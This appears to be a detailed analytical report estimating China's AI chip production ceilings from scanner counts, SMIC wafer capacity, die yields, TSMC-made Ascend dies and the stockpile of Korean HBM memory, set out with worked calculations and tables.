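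Lithography may limit China's output of AI chips less than is commonly thought. AI Futures Project calls restrictions on lithography scanners a crucial bottleneck and argues that China cannot expand 7 nm production without imports or better domestic scanners. That is true only if China does not move scanners from its other factories to 7 nm production. The restrictions have a clearer effect on the quality of each chip. Epoch AI expects SMIC to remain unable to print transistors denser than a 5 nm-class process until at least the end of the decade, which limits each accelerator's computing power.

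### Why the ceiling is so loose

Most of China's immersion scanners are used for chips other than AI chips. ASML said in July 2026 that the extra Chinese demand came primarily from logic chips for the domestic market, and Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of domestic immersion DUV lithography machines* describes the demand as mainly for mainstream rather than leading-edge logic. DRAM makers need immersion scanners too. If each of CXMT's roughly 265,000 wafers a month took 15 immersion exposures (again an assumed figure), CXMT alone would occupy about 32 scanners. A ceiling on AI chip production must still count every scanner that could be switched to AI chips, and the NXT:1980i can make both mature and 7 nm-class chips.

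Switching would be costly because a factory that gave up its scanners would lose sales of its existing products, and the receiving factory would need matching equipment for all the other steps. But 17 scanners is under a tenth of the 180, and a government that wanted more AI chips could probably arrange a transfer of that size.

Outsiders might not notice when chipmaking tools go to an advanced production line. According to a 2026 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, US officials need permission from the Chinese authorities to check where a tool has ended up, and the visits are escorted and take weeks or months to arrange. The report also cites Reuters reporting that Huali Microelectronics is preparing a new 7 nm line in Shanghai. Huali's factory was not on the Entity List, so it may have all its tools before governments agree that it is advanced enough to restrict.

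Company names are an unreliable guide to who uses the tools. Between 2023 and 2024, the American toolmaker Lam Research cut its sales to Chinese companies already under restrictions by about $900 million, while its revenue from all the companies restricted by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The committee interprets this as new companies taking over the work of the blacklisted ones. Sales records cannot prove that, but they show that a count based on named buyers quickly goes out of date.

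Stockpiling adds to the slack. China spent $38 billion on equipment and services from the five toolmakers in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022. Heise's *Lithography systems* reports that ASML attributes its own share of the increase to working through a backlog, having "underserved" China before 2022. Stockpiling and the backlog may both have contributed. An uninstalled scanner produces no wafers this year, but it counts toward the capacity ceiling because its owner could install it.

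The number of machines also understates their capacity, because scanners can be made faster after they are sold. ASML said in July that customers were buying productivity upgrades, many of them software that takes little machine time to install. Chinese factories have also turned to other suppliers, using secondary-market parts and engineers from outside firms to improve older ASML scanners enough to sustain 7 nm production, according to a December 2025 Financial Times report cited in the House committee's 2026 report. Making 180 scanners 20 percent faster would raise the ceiling as much as adding 36 machines, but the increase would not appear in scanner export data.

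### Whether other tools, materials or servicing give a tighter bound

Most of the extra exposures in multi-patterning also need their own etching, deposition and cleaning steps, so a factory could run short of those tools while its scanners stood idle. In principle the same formula applies, with etching steps in place of exposures, but nobody outside the industry has the numbers it requires. Immersion scanners can be counted because ASML has a near-monopoly on them. Etching and deposition tools are harder to count because Lam, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron compete with Chinese companies such as Naura and AMEC.

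These are also the tools China has done most to replace. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 6 percent in 2020 to 14 percent in 2023, mainly outside lithography. A ceiling based on imported etching tools would already leave out some capacity, and would leave out more each year.

Inspection equipment may be a more serious weakness for China, but it does not limit output in the same way. A factory with too few inspection tools can still process wafers, but it finds defects later and takes longer to learn what causes them, which lowers its yield. Because yield already reflects the shortage, adding inspection to the formula as a separate input would count the same problem twice.

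Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating, looks more promising because each exposure uses some up. AI Futures Project puts Chinese producers' share at below 1 percent even for DUV resists. Imports of immersion resist should therefore track the number of immersion exposures in China, including those on machines that no one has located. But factories also use the resist, like the scanners, for memory and mature chips. Imports could therefore reveal a large rise in total exposures, but little about how many were for AI chips.

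Limits on servicing, unlike a ban on new sales, would affect every scanner already in China, because scanners need replacement parts, repairs and software updates. One of the seven repair centers that ASML highlighted in its 2024 annual report is in China. Worse maintenance would reduce the productive hours in the formula. If productive time fell by half, to 35 percent, SMIC would need 33 scanners instead of 17 for its 60,000 wafers. China has enough scanners to cover that increase.

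A longer servicing ban would do more damage. Suppose a fifth of the scanners failed permanently each year without ASML's help. Of 370 machines, about 120 would remain after five years, still enough for more than 400,000 7 nm-class wafers a month at the central rate. If the government gave AI chips priority, output of mature chips and memory would fall first. Factories could also strip broken machines for parts. A ban would therefore lower the ceiling on AI chip production slowly, while raising the cost of the other chips made with the scanners. The actual failure rate is unknown because China has never had to run all its scanners without ASML.

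### Chinese immersion scanners

China's official 2015 industrial roadmap called for domestic immersion scanners by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. China's oldest lithography company, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), was founded in 2002 and has sold very few of its 90 nm-class dry scanners. As of the House committee's October 2025 report, no Chinese company had produced a commercially viable DUV machine.

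A newer effort centers on SiCarrier, a state-owned toolmaker with close ties to Huawei. The House committee lists Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company that builds lithography machines, among SiCarrier's subsidiaries. SMIC began testing a Yuliangsheng immersion scanner in 2025. According to *SMIC tests domestically developed immersion tool* (van Gerven, 2025), the scanner is meant for 28 nm chips but could make 7 nm chips with multi-patterning. Most of its parts are Chinese. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmap examined* recounts that the Financial Times compared the scanner to ASML's NXT:1950i, released in 2008, and that SMIC aimed to bring it into production lines from 2027.

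In July 2026 The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started manufacturing immersion scanners. A day later Reuters named the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. That identification rests on one anonymous source, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, which also reports that SMEE and Yuliangsheng are shareholders and that Aishengna seems to have absorbed engineers from both. The plan was to make five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze* by Sterling.

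The number of machines matters less than their speed, which no one has disclosed. Bits&Chips' *Precision makes headlines, productivity wins markets* argues that a first Chinese scanner probably processes only a handful of wafers an hour. As the wafer moves faster, bubbles form in the immersion water and droplets stay behind on the silicon, which spoils the alignment that multi-patterning depends on. The article puts the threshold for commercial use at around 100 wafers an hour.

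With 50 percent productive time and 35 exposures per wafer, 25 Chinese scanners would have the following effect:

| Speed | Wafers per month from 25 scanners | Chinese scanners needed for 60,000 wafers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per hour | 2,600 | about 580 |
| 100 per hour | 26,000 | about 60 |

Even the faster version would add only 4 percent to the 648,000 wafers a month that the 180 ASML scanners could support. Since that ceiling is far above actual output, the extra machines would not change any estimate of accelerator production for 2027. They matter because no foreign government licenses them and no foreign company reports their sale, so scanners would become harder to count if China came to rely on them.

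AI Futures Project estimates that China would reach large-scale 7 nm production on its own scanners between 2033 and 2036 if it took as long as ASML and TSMC did. It judges the Yuliangsheng prototype of 2025 to be about level with ASML's machines of 2007. ASML needed eight more years to ship a scanner capable of 7 nm work, and TSMC began commercial 7 nm production three years after that. A second method, which starts from SMEE's early milestones, gives 2032 to 2038.

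One company's history is weak evidence, and ASML was not copying anyone. Chinese engineers know which designs worked, can take ASML's machines apart and have hired some of its former staff. But a new scanner improves only when a factory uses it heavily and reports what goes wrong, and Chinese chipmakers have preferred to buy from ASML. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines by 2030. Aishengna's production plan came to light after both forecasts and makes the earlier date somewhat more plausible, but 25 unqualified machines fall far short of the large-scale use that AI Futures Project has in mind. Any such announcement also calls for caution because, according to CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts*, state money tends to produce a flurry of heavily promoted projects, many with little commercial result.

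ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October 2026 that Chinese lithography companies had made no significant progress and lacked motivation, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). Fouquet has an interest in reassuring shareholders, but his remark fits Dassen's warning about the MATCH Act. If Chinese chipmakers neglect domestic scanners because they can buy better ones, a complete ban would give them the motivation they lack.

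### The Chinese EUV effort

China's work on EUV is further behind. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a government-backed project had built a prototype containing parts salvaged from older ASML machines and others bought secondhand. People involved said building it would have been nearly impossible without former ASML employees. A team of about 100 recent graduates takes components apart to learn how to copy them.

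AI Futures Project considers China's prototype comparable to ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 or 2008. ASML's customers needed another 12 to 14 years to reach commercial production. The same interval would put China's commercial production at 2037 to 2039, and the group's other method gives 2038 to 2044. Patel's prediction of "pre-commercial" EUV tools by 2030 is closer to these dates than it seems, because ASML's own machines spent more than a decade at that stage. Researchers linked to Tsinghua University are trying to generate EUV light with a particle accelerator instead, which could shorten the wait if it works but is at an early stage.

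A working EUV machine would replace several immersion exposures with one. If EUV replaced 20 of the 35 immersion exposures on each wafer, a scanner that now supports 3,600 wafers a month could support 8,400. Fewer exposures should also reduce alignment errors and improve yield. The larger gain would come from letting SMIC move beyond the 5 nm class, which would put more computing power on every wafer.

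## Logic wafers: capacity, allocation and yield

China has far more immersion scanners than its 7 nm-class production lines need. The supply of logic dies therefore depends on how many wafers those lines process, how many of the wafers go to AI chips and how many dies on each wafer work.

Published figures for wafer starts differ by more than a factor of two, and reported yields differ by a factor of three. Nobody publishes the share of wafers used for AI chips.

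### SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below

SMIC reports its capacity as a single total in 200 mm-equivalent wafers, which was about 1.097 million a month in the second quarter of 2026, according to AnySilicon. A 300 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area, so the total equals about 488,000 wafers of that size a month. Only a small part of that capacity can make AI chips.

Patel and colleagues estimate SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. The figures come from SemiAnalysis's model, which tracks SMIC's expansion in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing. The 2026 figure would be about an eighth of SMIC's total capacity.

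In February 2026 Nikkei's unnamed sources put China's output of advanced wafers below 20,000 a month, much lower than SemiAnalysis's figure, and said the country was aiming for 100,000 within one to two years, according to Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026). Free Malaysia Today's *China aims to triple AI chip output, reducing Nvidia’s dependency* (2025) relays an earlier Financial Times report that SMIC planned to double its 7 nm capacity in 2026. Doubling would give 90,000 wafers a month from SemiAnalysis's figure but less than 40,000 from Nikkei's, so the plan doesn't settle which figure is right.

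The bank UBS gives a third estimate, based on discussions with the industry. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* quotes a UBS note that puts the "combined capacity expansion" of several advanced factories at 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month in 2025 and 50,000 to 60,000 or more in 2026, with a Chinese target of 150,000 to 160,000 by the end of 2027. Tom's Hardware treats the 2025 figure as China's total capacity at 28 nm and below, which would leave SMIC's 7 nm lines with considerably less. But "expansion" may mean capacity added each year, and three years of such additions would come close to the target. In that case, UBS expected a much faster build-out than SemiAnalysis did.

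Part of the gap between Nikkei and SemiAnalysis may come from the difference between output and capacity. Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, told analysts that the company had bought some key equipment early and might not be able to use it in 2026 because it had not yet bought the supporting tools. An estimate based on tool purchases can therefore exceed the number of wafers a factory processes.

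Zhao also expected SMIC to add capacity for about 40,000 wafers a month (300 mm equivalent) during 2026, across all its processes. The growth from 45,000 to 60,000 in SemiAnalysis's figures would take 15,000 of that, which is believable. Nikkei's target would need more than 80,000 wafers a month of new capacity within two years, which is everything SMIC would add at that pace, although the target also covers other companies' factories.

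SMIC's revenue provides a weak check on how many advanced wafers it makes. *是时候重估中芯国际了* (Eastland, 2026) calculates that SMIC earned an average of $2,174 per 300 mm-equivalent wafer in the first half of 2026, compared with $8,940 at TSMC. If SMIC had sold 60,000 advanced wafers a month at TSMC's average price, they would have brought in $1.6 billion a quarter. That is half of the $3.19 billion in third-quarter revenue that *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports. SMIC's other wafers would then have sold for about $1,270 each. That looks low, so SMIC probably either made fewer than 60,000 advanced wafers a month or charged much less than TSMC's average for them.

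### From wafers to working dies

The number of dies that fit on a round wafer is approximately:

Dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)

Here *d* is the wafer's diameter in millimeters and *A* is the die's area in square millimeters. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. A 300 mm wafer holds about 80 dies of the size used in the Ascend 910C (665 mm²) or about 143 of the size used in the Ascend 950 (400 mm²). The 910C figure matches the count that one source gave CSIS.

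If defects land at random and a single one ruins a die, the share of good dies is:

Yield = e^(−D × A)

*D* is the average number of defects per square centimeter, and *A* is now in square centimeters. Epoch AI's illustration, in which a 137 mm² phone chip yields 70 percent, implies a *D* of 0.26. At that density, a 665 mm² die yields 18 percent and a 400 mm² die yields 35 percent, so one wafer gives about 14 good 665 mm² dies or 51 good 400 mm² dies.

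The CSIS source put SMIC's yield on 910C dies at 20 percent in early 2025, while other reports range from 35 to 65 percent. Grunewald used a mean of 43 percent. The table converts each yield into a defect density and applies that density to the smaller die.

| Yield of a 665 mm² die | Defects per cm² | Good 665 mm² dies per wafer | Good 400 mm² dies per wafer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 0.26 | 14 | 51 | 3.6 |
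| 20% | 0.24 | 16 | 54 | 3.4 |
| 35% | 0.16 | 28 | 76 | 2.7 |
| 43% | 0.13 | 35 | 86 | 2.5 |
| 65% | 0.06 | 52 | 111 | 2.1 |

The CSIS figure implies a phone-chip yield of 72 percent, which fits Epoch's illustration well. To get from 20 percent to 65 percent, SMIC would have had to eliminate almost three-quarters of its defects. It may have done so, but some of the spread could also come from different definitions of a working die. A designer can switch off a faulty core and sell the chip as a weaker model. The formula counts only flawless dies, so a report that includes these partly disabled ones gives a higher yield for the same wafer.

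Patel and colleagues' widely read claim that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for "millions of Ascend die per month" appears to be a slip. At 80 dies of the 910C's size per wafer, 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million. About 320,000 of those would work at a 20 percent yield, and about a million at 65 percent. "Per year" fits much better, since the same yields give 4 million to 12 million good dies a year. It also fits their remark that SMIC's entire advanced capacity could make tens of millions of dies a year. 3DTested reports the same claim as several million chips a year.

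### What the smaller die gains

At Epoch's defect density, a wafer yields 3.6 times as many good dies for the 950 as for the 910C, because about 1.8 times as many fit and each is twice as likely to work. That is 25 pairs of good dies per wafer instead of 7. Each 950 is weaker, at about half an H100 compared with 0.77 for the 910C, but the wafer still provides 2.3 times as much computing power. Huawei could therefore raise its output considerably without SMIC starting more wafers. The gain shrinks as the process improves (last column of the table), because removing defects helps large dies most.

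This comparison assumes the same defect density for both chips, but they are made on different processes. SMIC makes the 910C on its N+2 process and the 950PR on the newer N+3, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, took apart Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip and found that N+3 is about as dense as TSMC's N6 process but needs far more aggressive multi-patterning to reach that density, which may cause more defects. If N+3 had 2.2 times the defect density assumed in Epoch's illustration, a wafer would give only 14 good 950 dies and the advantage over the 910C would disappear.

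There is some evidence that N+3 is that bad. TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) estimates yields of around 20 percent for N+3 and its successor, N+4, but the implications depend on the die size. If 20 percent is the yield of a 400 mm² die, a wafer gives 29 good ones, twice as many as the 14 good 910C dies. If it is the yield of a 140 mm² phone chip, only 1 percent of 400 mm² dies would work. Huawei would then need more than a million wafers to meet its 2026 target of 750,000 950PRs, while SemiAnalysis puts the capacity of all SMIC's advanced lines at 720,000 wafers a year. So if Huawei is anywhere near its target, the yield on phone chips must be well above 20 percent.

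TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argued in March that N+3 would not be viable for data-center chips because their larger dies would yield too poorly. According to Epoch, the 950PR was already in mass production that quarter. Low yield evidently did not stop Huawei from making the chip, though it could still require more wafers per working chip.

### Eight months from wafer to accelerator

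Tom's Hardware reports that JP Morgan estimates SMIC's Ascend wafers take about eight months to become packaged accelerators, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC. An accelerator finished in 2026 therefore began as a logic wafer between May 2025 and April 2026.

If capacity grew steadily during 2026 between the levels that Patel and colleagues forecast, wafer starts for the year would total no more than about 550,000. Grunewald's estimate of 3.3 million packages assumes 720,000 wafer starts. With 550,000, the estimate would fall to about 2.5 million packages, still far above the memory ceiling.

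The delay also slows learning, because engineers who change an early process step may wait most of a year to see how the finished accelerator performs. Tests on the wafer give them some answers sooner.

### Who gets the wafers

Allocation is the hardest of these parameters to observe. SMIC reports its revenue by product type, and Gasgoo's *SMIC Q2 China Revenue Surges 22%!* (2026) lists the shares for the second quarter: consumer electronics 44 percent, smartphones 17, industrial and automotive 17, computers and tablets 16, and connected devices 7. None of these categories isolates AI accelerators. Zhao's comments about "AI-related" demand don't isolate them either, because he includes power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers.

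An analyst can instead estimate how many wafers each customer would need. The following table uses Epoch's defect density for all chips and assumes that 80 percent of accelerators survive packaging, that Huawei needs 40 million phone chips a year, and that a Cambricon accelerator uses as much silicon as a 910C. Cambricon's target of 500,000 accelerators in 2026 comes from a Bloomberg report that TrendForce cites.

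| Product | Wafers needed per month |
|---|---|
| 40 million Huawei phone chips | 10,400 |
| 430,000 Ascend 910Cs (Epoch's 2026 estimate) | 6,300 |
| 1.07 million Ascend 950s (Epoch's 2026 estimate) | 4,400 |
| 500,000 Cambricon accelerators | 7,300 |
| Total | 28,400 |

This demand would fill less than half of SemiAnalysis's capacity figure of 60,000 wafers a month, but it would exceed Nikkei's figure of 20,000. Grunewald's finding that Huawei has logic capacity to spare therefore depends heavily on which figure is right. If Nikkei's figure is right, logic could be nearly as scarce as memory.

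Industry reports describe SMIC's 7nm capacity as scarce. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call it a more immediate constraint than chip design. TrendForce names Biren, Moore Threads, MetaX, Alibaba's T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin among the companies that rely on SMIC's N+2 process alongside Huawei and Cambricon, and doubts that SMIC can supply enough wafers for Cambricon to meet its target. Tom's Hardware points out that SMIC would have to rebalance its commitments to other important customers to give Cambricon any extra wafers.

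SMIC's utilization rate, the share of its capacity in use, also suggests that the company has little spare capacity. The rate reached 97.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Eastland. Management has said that it usually tops out at about 95 percent because research and product testing take up some capacity, Channel Insider reports. If the advanced lines made up an eighth of SMIC's capacity and every other line was full, the advanced lines would still have been at least 78 percent full. At a capacity of 60,000 wafers a month, that is about 47,000 wafers, well above the 28,400 in the table.

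The missing wafers have several possible explanations. SMIC may have fewer advanced lines than SemiAnalysis thinks, or its yields may be worse than in Epoch's illustration. Huawei may also be stockpiling dies until it can find memory for them, and the other designers may take more than the table allows. Fewer lines or worse yields would lower the ceiling on accelerators. A stockpile would raise the ceiling for later years, because Huawei could package the dies as soon as it had the memory.

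Huawei must also divide its own wafers between phones and AI. Patel and colleagues expected Ascend's share of SMIC's capacity to be fairly low because phone chips made better business sense. At Epoch's defect density, one wafer supplies the processors for about 320 phones or the dies for seven 910Cs. Even so, Grunewald's assumption that half of Huawei's wafers, or 22,500 a month, go to other products seems to allow more than phones need. That many wafers could supply 87 million phones a year, more than twice the number assumed in the table. Huawei also needs processors for servers and network equipment, but Patel and colleagues believe that TSMC has made many of those.

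IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* reports, based on what people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs and as many as 1.6 million Ascend dies in total in 2026. The larger figure is about a sixth of the 9.4 million dies in Grunewald's model. Making that many dies would take about 9,400 wafers a month at 14 good dies per wafer, or 3,800 at 35.

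Patel and colleagues also argued that Huawei could easily shift wafers from phones to AI, because rival phone makers such as Oppo and Xiaomi could keep buying their chips from TSMC. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 weakens that argument. Until then, foundries could make chips for Chinese designers at 16 nm and below without a license if they verified that each chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. According to 经济观察报's *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (2026), the rule ended that exemption, and designers whose new chips lack a US classification must now wait for case-by-case approval or find a factory in mainland China. The newspaper also relays market reports that TSMC has paused the affected orders, though TSMC had not confirmed them.

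If those reports are right, makers of phone, car and optical-network chips will compete with Huawei for SMIC's production lines. But some of these companies can use SMIC's older processes, and Beijing could tell SMIC to prioritize AI chips. Production takes eight months, so any loss of Ascend wafers in late November would not reduce the supply of finished accelerators until about July 2027.

### The dies that TSMC made

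A count of Chinese wafers would miss one of Huawei's largest sources of logic dies, TSMC. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of US export controls. The same die also works in the older 910B, which needs only one.

Epoch AI puts the value of the TSMC wafers at roughly $500 million, which is consistent with 2.9 million dies. With a perfect yield, that many dies would take about 36,000 wafers, which implies a price of just under $14,000 each. If TSMC charged $10,000 a wafer, Huawei got 50,000 wafers and about 72 percent of the dies worked. SMIC would have needed about 180,000 wafers to match that supply at its early yield of 16 good dies per wafer. By SemiAnalysis's figures, that is four months of production at SMIC's entire advanced capacity as of the end of 2025.

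Huawei may have used the TSMC dies in nearly every Ascend it finished in 2024 and 2025. Patel and colleagues estimate that it shipped 507,000 units in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and that 653,000 of its 805,000 units in 2025 were 910Cs. Those accelerators contain about 2.0 million to 2.2 million dies. If a quarter of packages failed, Huawei used 2.6 million to 3.0 million dies to make them, about as many as TSMC supplied.

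Huawei's accelerator output through the end of 2025 is poor evidence of what SMIC can make, because it includes dies made in Taiwan. Dividing that output by SMIC's wafer starts would overstate how many dies SMIC gets from each wafer. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make a further 2.5 million Ascend dies in 2025. If it did, Huawei entered 2026 with at least 2.4 million unpackaged dies from the two foundries combined, enough for 1.2 million 910Cs before packaging losses. A ceiling for 2026 or 2027 should count these dies as opening stock.

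Physical inspection is the best evidence of who made a given die. Analysts cut through the silicon, photograph it with an electron microscope and measure the spacing of its features, which differs between foundries and processes. Ahmad and Wagner measured the height of the standard cells, the repeating blocks from which designers build logic, as 228 nm in the Kirin 9030 and 240 nm in a chip made on TSMC's N6 process. The height on SMIC's N+2 process is 252 nm.

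Analysts identified TSMC's dies in the 910C through the same kind of inspection, but they cannot determine those dies' share of production this way without a large, representative sample. If they opened five randomly chosen 910Cs and found TSMC dies in all of them, SMIC could still have supplied the dies for up to 45 percent of all 910Cs, at 95 percent confidence. Real samples are also not random, because analysts open whatever they can buy, and units from one batch probably share a source.

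### Factories outside SMIC

A ceiling based on SMIC's capacity also omits any advanced wafers that other Chinese factories make. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that a plant dedicated to Huawei's AI chips would start production by the end of that year and two more in 2026. Their combined output could exceed what SMIC's similar lines were producing at the time, according to Free Malaysia Today's account. The Financial Times could not establish who owned the plants, and Huawei said it did not plan to have its own.

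Patel and colleagues believe Huawei does own and operate them. Their main evidence is equipment spending. They estimate that Huawei bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 but $7.3 billion of it in 2024, which made it the world's fourth-largest customer. They also describe large new cleanrooms and a growing number of shell companies linked to Huawei.

SMIC spent $8.4 billion on property, plant and equipment in 2025 and expected to add about 40,000 wafers of monthly capacity in 2026, which implies a rough price of $210 million per 1,000 wafers a month. At that price, the $7.3 billion would pay for capacity of about 35,000 wafers a month. The true figure for 7 nm-class logic is probably much lower, because advanced lines cost more than the mature ones that make up most of SMIC's expansion, and because Huawei bought some of the tools in order to copy them. Still, the spending is large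 enough to make the Financial Times report plausible.

Huawei's denial does not rule out the plants, because a local government or a partner company could own a factory that works only for Huawei. Ownership makes no difference to a production estimate. But spending on tools does not prove that a factory is producing 7 nm-class wafers. In February 2026, Tom's Hardware described two Huawei-linked companies, PengXinWei and Dongguan Guangmao, as still building pilot lines and development capacity, and named SMIC as the only Chinese company able to make 7 nm-class chips.

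SMIC has since lost that position, if reports about Hua Hong Group, the parent of Huali Microelectronics, are correct. heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* says the group can now make 7 nm-class chips and expects several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. At 51 good dies per wafer, 5,000 wafers a month would supply about 1.5 million Ascend 950 die pairs a year, which matches Epoch's estimate of Huawei's total Ascend production in 2026. A new line would start with a lower yield, and Huawei may not be the customer, but none of this output would appear in SMIC's accounts.

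## Foreign memory: drawing down the Samsung and SK Hynix stockpile

Huawei's logic dies also need memory, and through 2025 most of it came from South Korea. Chinese companies bought it before the United States banned such sales at the end of 2024. Since then Huawei has been using up a stock that it cannot legally replace, and an analyst can treat that stock as an account:

Stacks left = stacks bought before the ban + stacks smuggled since − stacks used

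Neither Huawei nor its suppliers publish any of these quantities.

### The export rule of December 2024

The ban is part of *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control office. It took effect on December 2, 2024, but sellers of HBM had until December 31 to comply. The rule applies to memory made in South Korea because it covers foreign products made with American technology, software or tools. Samsung and SK Hynix therefore need a US license to ship HBM to China, and applications to supply Chinese-owned companies face a presumption of denial.

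The rule defines HBM by its bandwidth per unit area and controls anything above 2 GB per second per square millimeter. Each stack in a 910C supplies about 400 GB per second, so it would fall outside the control only if its area were more than 200 mm², roughly twice the area of a typical stack. The bureau notes that every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded the threshold. Patel and colleagues describe the control as applying only to memory more advanced than HBM2E, the generation Huawei uses in the 910C. If that were right, Huawei could legally buy more HBM2E, and the stockpile would not limit its output.

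The rule exempts HBM that shares a package with a processor if the package's main function is processing. Other controls apply to such a package if its processor is powerful enough. This exemption explains much of the smuggling since 2025.

### How many stacks China bought

Nearly every estimate starts from SemiAnalysis's figure of 13 million stacks. Samsung shipped 7 million of its 11.4 million stacks in the month between the rule's announcement and the compliance date. SemiAnalysis cites its own data for these numbers and does not explain how it counted them.

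Samsung could not have made 7 million stacks in a month, because memory takes several months to produce. It must have drawn on existing inventory and wafers already in the factory. That is plausible, since Samsung had struggled to sell its HBM to Western accelerator makers, and Grunewald and Akula (2026) report in *High-Bandwidth Memory* that Washington had been signaling the controls for nine months. They value the 7 million stacks at more than $1 billion, or at least $143 each. The 7 million may also cover more than a month, because Patel and colleagues refer in the same passage to what Samsung exported "in that one quarter".

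Grunewald and Akula divide the stockpile differently. They attribute 6 million stacks before the rule and 7 million after it to Samsung, which leaves nothing for other suppliers. SemiAnalysis's figures imply that Samsung directly supplied only 4.4 million before the rule, with 1.6 million coming from other companies or by indirect routes. These add up to 6 million, so Grunewald and Akula probably credited both amounts to Samsung. Their total therefore doesn't independently support SemiAnalysis's.

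If SemiAnalysis is right, SK Hynix made at most 1.6 million of the 13 million stacks, or 12 percent. It made at least some of them, since Bloomberg reported that TechInsights had found Samsung HBM2E in one 910C and SK Hynix HBM2E in another. Two chips are far too small a sample to estimate the proportions. Even if only 12 percent of 910Cs contained SK Hynix memory, two chosen at random would include one of each kind about a fifth of the time.

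Both companies deny supplying Huawei. SK Hynix told Bloomberg it had ended all transactions with Huawei after the 2020 US restrictions. Samsung said it complied with US export rules and had no business relationship with the companies named. These statements are consistent with the teardown, because Huawei could have obtained the memory through other buyers. Patel and colleagues believe Samsung's Chinese customers passed it on. Bloomberg could not establish when or how Huawei got the stacks.

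It is also unclear how many of the 13 million went to Huawei. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, attributed the entire stockpile to Huawei in April 2025. By September, SemiAnalysis was attributing it to China as a whole, and Grunewald and Akula name Baidu as another buyer.

### From 13 million stacks to a ceiling

The ceiling of 1.6 million 910Cs from 13 million stacks assumes that every package works. The same stacks would make 1.3 million working 910Cs at a packaging yield of 80 percent, or 1.1 million at 70 percent.

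The limit applies to all years together, since Huawei can use each stack only once. It is also specific to the 910C. The older 910B carries 64 GB in four stacks, so the same memory could have supplied more than 3 million 910Bs. Most of the AI chips Huawei built in 2024 were 910Bs, so any account of the stockpile has to count the two chips separately.

### Epoch AI's balance

Epoch AI estimates how much of the stockpile remained at the start of 2026. It assumes that each stack holds 16 GB, that 80 percent of the stacks went to Huawei and that 80 percent of packages survived assembly. It then subtracts the memory in the accelerators Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025.

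| Step | Calculation | Million GB |
|---|---|---|
| China's purchases | 13 million × 16 GB | 208.0 |
| Huawei's share | × 80% | 166.4 |
| Memory in finished 910Bs | 300,000 × 64 GB | 19.2 |
| Memory in finished 910Cs | 610,000 × 128 GB | 78.1 |
| Memory used, including failed packages | (19.2 + 78.1) ÷ 80% | 121.6 |
| Memory left for 2026 | 166.4 − 121.6 | 44.8 |

The remaining 44.8 million GB is the 2.8 million stacks, or 280,000 910Cs after packaging losses, with which Huawei began 2026.

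The whole calculation reduces to one line:

910Cs left (millions) = 1.625 × Huawei's share × packaging yield − 0.76

The first number is 13 million stacks divided by eight. The last is Huawei's earlier output, with each 910B counted as half a 910C because it uses half the memory. Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results:

| Changed assumption | 910Cs left for 2026 |
|---|---|
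| None | 280,000 |
| Huawei's share is 70% | 150,000 |
| Huawei's share is 90% | 410,000 |
| Huawei's share is 100% | 540,000 |
| Packaging yield is 70% | 150,000 |
| Packaging yield is 90% | 410,000 |
| China bought 10% fewer stacks | 176,000 |
| China bought 10% more stacks | 384,000 |
| Huawei's earlier output was 10% higher | 204,000 |
| Huawei's earlier output was 10% lower | 356,000 |

The result is so sensitive because it is a small difference between two large numbers. On Epoch's assumptions, Huawei had enough memory for 1.04 million 910Cs and had used enough for 760,000, leaving enough for 280,000. Raising Huawei's share from 80 to 90 percent increases the supply by an eighth, enough for another 130,000 910Cs. Past use stays the same, so the whole increase is added to the remainder, which grows by almost half. With these figures, a 1 percent error in the supply causes a 3.7 percent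 error in the remainder (1.04 million ÷ 280,000). This multiple rises as Huawei uses up the stock, so the estimate is least reliable when the stock is nearly gone.

Several assumptions could be wrong at once. Suppose Huawei's share and the packaging yield could each be off by 10 percentage points, and China's purchases and Huawei's earlier output could each be off by 10 percent. If these errors are independent, the combined range is about 56,000 to 504,000 910Cs. The high end is nine times the low end, even though each input is off by at most an eighth.

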